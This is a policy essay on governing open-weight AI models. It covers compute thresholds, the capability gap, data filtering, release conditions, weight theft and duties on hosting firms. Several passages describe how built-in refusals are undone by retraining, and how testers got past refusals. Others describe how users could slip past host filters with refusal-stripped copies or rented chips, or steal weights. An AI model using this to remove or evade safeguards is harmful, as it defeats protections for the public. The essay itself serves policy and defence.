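| With the developer | The developer, its regulator, its compute provider | Filters, identity checks and suspensions; the provider can withhold chips for serving | The provider cannot see whether the filters work |
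| On a cloud firm's hosting platform | The host, and the developer through its contract with the host | Filters and records of requests | Customers can rent bare chips instead, if the weights are public |
| With a thief | Almost nobody | Providers can refuse a thief they recognise | The thief may own chips or rent a few unnoticed |
| Published | Hosts, for the users they serve | Filters, records, licence terms | Anyone can run a private copy |

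A developer that keeps its model weights private can install a new filter for every user overnight. Its compute provider cannot write that filter, but it can withhold the chips used to serve the public. If OpenAI used about half its compute for serving in December 2025, that was the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s. This is over a thousand times the roughly 760 that a foreign data centre may rent to a Chinese developer without a licence under the November 2026 export rule.

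The developer's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, which the developer also cannot update or recall. A group running the copy on 16 rented chips would look like any other small customer to the cloud provider, and an intelligence service would use its own hardware.

Publishing a model's weights has much the same technical effect as having them stolen, except that everyone gets them. The legal position is different. Respectable companies would refuse to host a stolen model, but they would compete to host a published one, and governments can regulate those companies.

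### Why a limit sized for training does little about serving

Suppose a customer runs 760 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent of their peak speed:

760 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer would need about 385 days to reach the threshold and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 760 chips is therefore a strict limit on training a frontier model from scratch.

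Serving a model first requires enough chip memory to hold its weights. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips would hold the weights. But chips usually come eight to a server, and the model also needs memory for its users' text, so 16 chips is more realistic. The same 760 chips could then run 47 copies.

Leading open-weight models can be larger than that. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 8 bits per parameter, it would need 2,800 gigabytes. But many developers store weights more compactly. A copy on Hugging Face, listed with the model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or roughly 1,600 gigabytes in total.

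| Model | Memory for weights | Chips that could hold them | Chips in whole servers | Copies on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 at 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 35 | 40 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 as stored on Hugging Face | About 1,620 GB | 21 | 24 | 31 |

Each copy can answer many people at once. Most large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that uses 50 billion needs about 10¹¹ operations per token, or two for each parameter used. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, 760 chips could produce about 300,000 tokens a second, enough to give 3,000 people 100 tokens a second each, which is faster than anyone reads.

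Somebody seeking help with an attack needs only one copy of a model. To catch a customer running a single trillion-parameter model on 16 chips, the limit in the export rule would have to fall from 12 million TPP to about 250,000. The rule would then cover any business with two servers of AI chips, and a regulator could not examine each of those businesses as it might examine a few dozen frontier developers.

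### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

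Earlier open models were behind by similar amounts at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These few figures show no steady trend. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other tests mostly give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's broad index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so private tests may better show how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

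Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI later estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of AISI's July range (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

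Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also quickly getting better at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

Few people could run one of these models at home. The Hugging Face copy of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 50 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. But smaller models eventually reach similar scores. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is over a year old and used standard benchmarks, so it is a weak guide to when a home computer will run a model that matches current hacking agents,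 which must sustain a long attack without losing track.

Renting chips is quicker than waiting for a smaller model. Heim and Egan's 2023 prices work out at about $5 an hour for each H100, so the 40 chips needed to run a private copy of Kimi K3 would cost around $200 an hour, which a criminal gang could afford but a curious teenager would find expensive.

### How well built-in refusals survive further training

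Refusal training is the one safeguard most developers build into the model itself, and it does not last well once other people have the weights. AISI says they can often reverse it easily. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards permanent and found that further training consistently undid them within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

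In one of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, a leading safeguard added after the main training quickly stopped working when they retrained the model on harmless text. A hospital or law firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that late training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which more training can remove.

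No compute threshold would catch this kind of retraining. The longest runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on two chips. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, the same number of tokens would take about 10²⁰ FLOP, which 760 H100s could supply in about five minutes.

Some recent open-weight models have weak safeguards even as released. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals without retraining it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on ability but far behind on safety.

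### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A safeguard built into the weights would be much more useful if it survived retraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried to build one by removing hazardous biology from the data before training. Their software searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. For part of the data, a small AI model then reviewed the documents that contained at least two of those terms and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

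"Deep Ignorance" trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove material on dual-use biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, in one test format no better than chance, and just as well on unrelated subjects. They still resisted relearning the biology after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed, more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

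The result makes sense if refusal training hides knowledge that the model still has. A filtered model never learned most of that knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it, which requires good teaching material. Another research team spent over $200,000 assembling the harmless substitute material and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used. Dangerous material might be harder to collect, though they caution that nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

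Their safeguard has several weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found the information could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. But none of the combinations of safeguards they tested held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.
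- Filtering seems to work on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It does not reliably prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests.
- The models were small, and training stopped once the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on a standard test of the subject. A frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the rest of biology.
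- As the researchers say themselves, 300 million tokens is not very much retraining.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

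| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without them the new model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and they removed only about a sixth of that gain. AISI's tests suggest that the released version is about as good at attacking networks as the best closed models were in June.

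This is weaker evidence about filtering than it appears, because Moonshot did not train the model from scratch. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was still there. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, since a model that can repair code already knows much of what it needs to break code, whereas facts about a virus overlap less with the rest of medicine.

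Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing a model that was better at hacking than any existing open model. By its own test it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model still scored higher. But that also meant anyone willing to download DeepSeek's model instead could get around the cuts, so they did little to stop such people.

A condition on training could require developers to exclude hazardous documents from the training data. A cloud provider could not check the data, but a tester could check the finished model by retraining it as an attacker would and measuring whether the hazardous ability returned. At the scale O'Brien and colleagues used, this test takes very little computing power. It would also catch a developer that had only reworded the hazardous documents, which an inspection of file records would miss.

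### A condition on release

Such a test is most useful before publication, when a bad result can still change the decision to publish. A supplier could require developers, as a condition of service, to get a tester's approval before publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of ability. It would enforce this by threatening to withhold future chips or close the developer's cloud account. That is a heavy penalty for a company that wants to train another model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

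Some developers already leave time for testing before they publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the newest closed models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

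Eleven days was enough for a preliminary assessment but seems short for a full one that includes retraining the model and giving it the tools an attacker would use. These voluntary delays also did not require Moonshot or Z.ai to change its plans after a bad result. A legal condition could set a longer interval and, more importantly, give somebody the power to block a release.

Regulators would also have to choose what to compare a model with. Moonshot compared its model with the most capable existing open models. This is somewhat reasonable because another model of the same ability adds little to what attackers can already get. But if every developer may match the best open model, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. An absolute limit avoids that problem, but it would also forbid some releases that made almost no difference, which developers would resent.

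An American condition would not have affected the best open-weight models of late 2026. It could have applied to Amazon's Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure. A scheme that relied on cloud providers would also put Amazon in an awkward position. Amazon published one of the strongest open models on 1 December, so it would be enforcing a limit on its own product.

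There is little sign of such a law in the United States. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China's draft export controls may go further in one respect. InternetUA reports they would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. A general coding model can do some of both. But the draft also offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it is hard to predict whether the Chinese government would stop a company from publishing such a model.

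### Keeping closed weights from being stolen

Open developers currently take three to seven months to catch up with the best closed model. A thief who stole that model's weights would skip this delay and could then publish the weights.

Compute providers already measure how much data leaves a cluster, and they could also cap it. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3, which takes up 1,620 gigabytes, would take about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. The model's answers use much less bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, the 300,000 tokens a second calculated above come to only 1.2 megabytes a second, and copying the weights at that rate would take more than two weeks. A cap not far above the normal flow of answers would give security staff time to notice that the weights were being copied.

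Outbound data is harder to cap on real clusters, because they also send images, logs, backups and new models to other sites. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so guards and access rules still matter. But these are ordinary engineering problems, and a contract or licence can require specific solutions.

Data exclusion would limit the damage from stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could help closed models too, and that a company could keep sensitive biology information in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions could consult. Someone who stole the weights would then get the model without the database.

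### Duties on firms that host open models

Most people who use a large open-weight model use a copy on somebody else's chips, because that is much cheaper than running their own. In AISI's tests, a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Running a private copy of a large model for a single hour would cost far more than that. Requiring hosts to filter requests to the most capable models would therefore reach most casual users, and the large platforms already have the filters.

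The duty would have to cover retrained versions as well as the originals, or a customer could upload a copy with the refusals removed and run it on the host's chips.

Developers could impose similar duties through copyright licences. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require filters, and a government with influence over Moonshot could insist that it do so. But the licence exempts companies that use the model only internally, and the prospect of breaching copyright will not deter somebody planning a crime.

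Serious attackers can also get around a duty on hosts by renting bare chips or using a host in a country without the duty. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made compute chokepoints partly obsolete because so many companies and people can now run these models. Ansari also cites Gomes, who thinks restricting open models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Both arguments are stronger for organised groups than for casual misuse. A person who gives up when a website blocks their request may never rent a server, and a host's records can help investigators find someone who does.

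The cost of a real attack suggests how many people would persist. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study the period between when a security fix is published and when users receive it. The model turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone willing to spend that could probably also afford some hours on private chips.

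### The case for open release

Restrictions on open weights would also deprive legitimate users of their benefits. AISI, which has documented the risks in detail, notes that an organisation can run an open model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. That last benefit looks more valuable after the American government forced Anthropic to disable new models in June 2026.

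Mozilla's examples have little to do with frontier competition. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa identify diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A release condition based on capability would not affect models like these, but it would affect businesses and governments that want their own near-frontier model.

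Researchers depend on open weights too. AISI uses them for some of its safety research, and outsiders can check the findings of *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues published their models. They withheld the documents they had filtered out of the training data, which is a reasonable compromise that other developers could copy.

The defensive argument for open models is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers use the same skills to find flaws. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations examine their own software. Aspen Digital cites evaluations in which GLM-5.2 performed well beside Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. Open models most help small companies and public bodies that cannot afford the best closed models or are not allowed to send their code to an outside company.

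But defenders have to repair a flaw and get the repair to every user, while an attacker needs only one user who has not installed it. Lee's experiment shows how an open model can be used to exploit the delay before everyone has the repair. After a wave of critical flaws in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, although the strain on emergency responders seemed to be a sign of the system working. Neither source settles whether open models have so far helped attackers more than defenders. Closed models found many of the October flaws, so open models are not solely responsible for the resulting risks or benefits.

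Limiting what models know has fewer downsides for biological weapons than for hacking. A hospital or a software company loses almost nothing if its model knows little about making viruses more contagious, and the few laboratories that need such knowledge could get it through a closed service that checks who they are. If filtering adds as little expense and does as little harm in larger models as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, developers could exclude this material before training and run a retraining test before release at little expense, and they could still publish their weights. No comparable filter has yet worked well for hacking, so a strict condition would mean delaying or forbidding the release of models that many defenders want.
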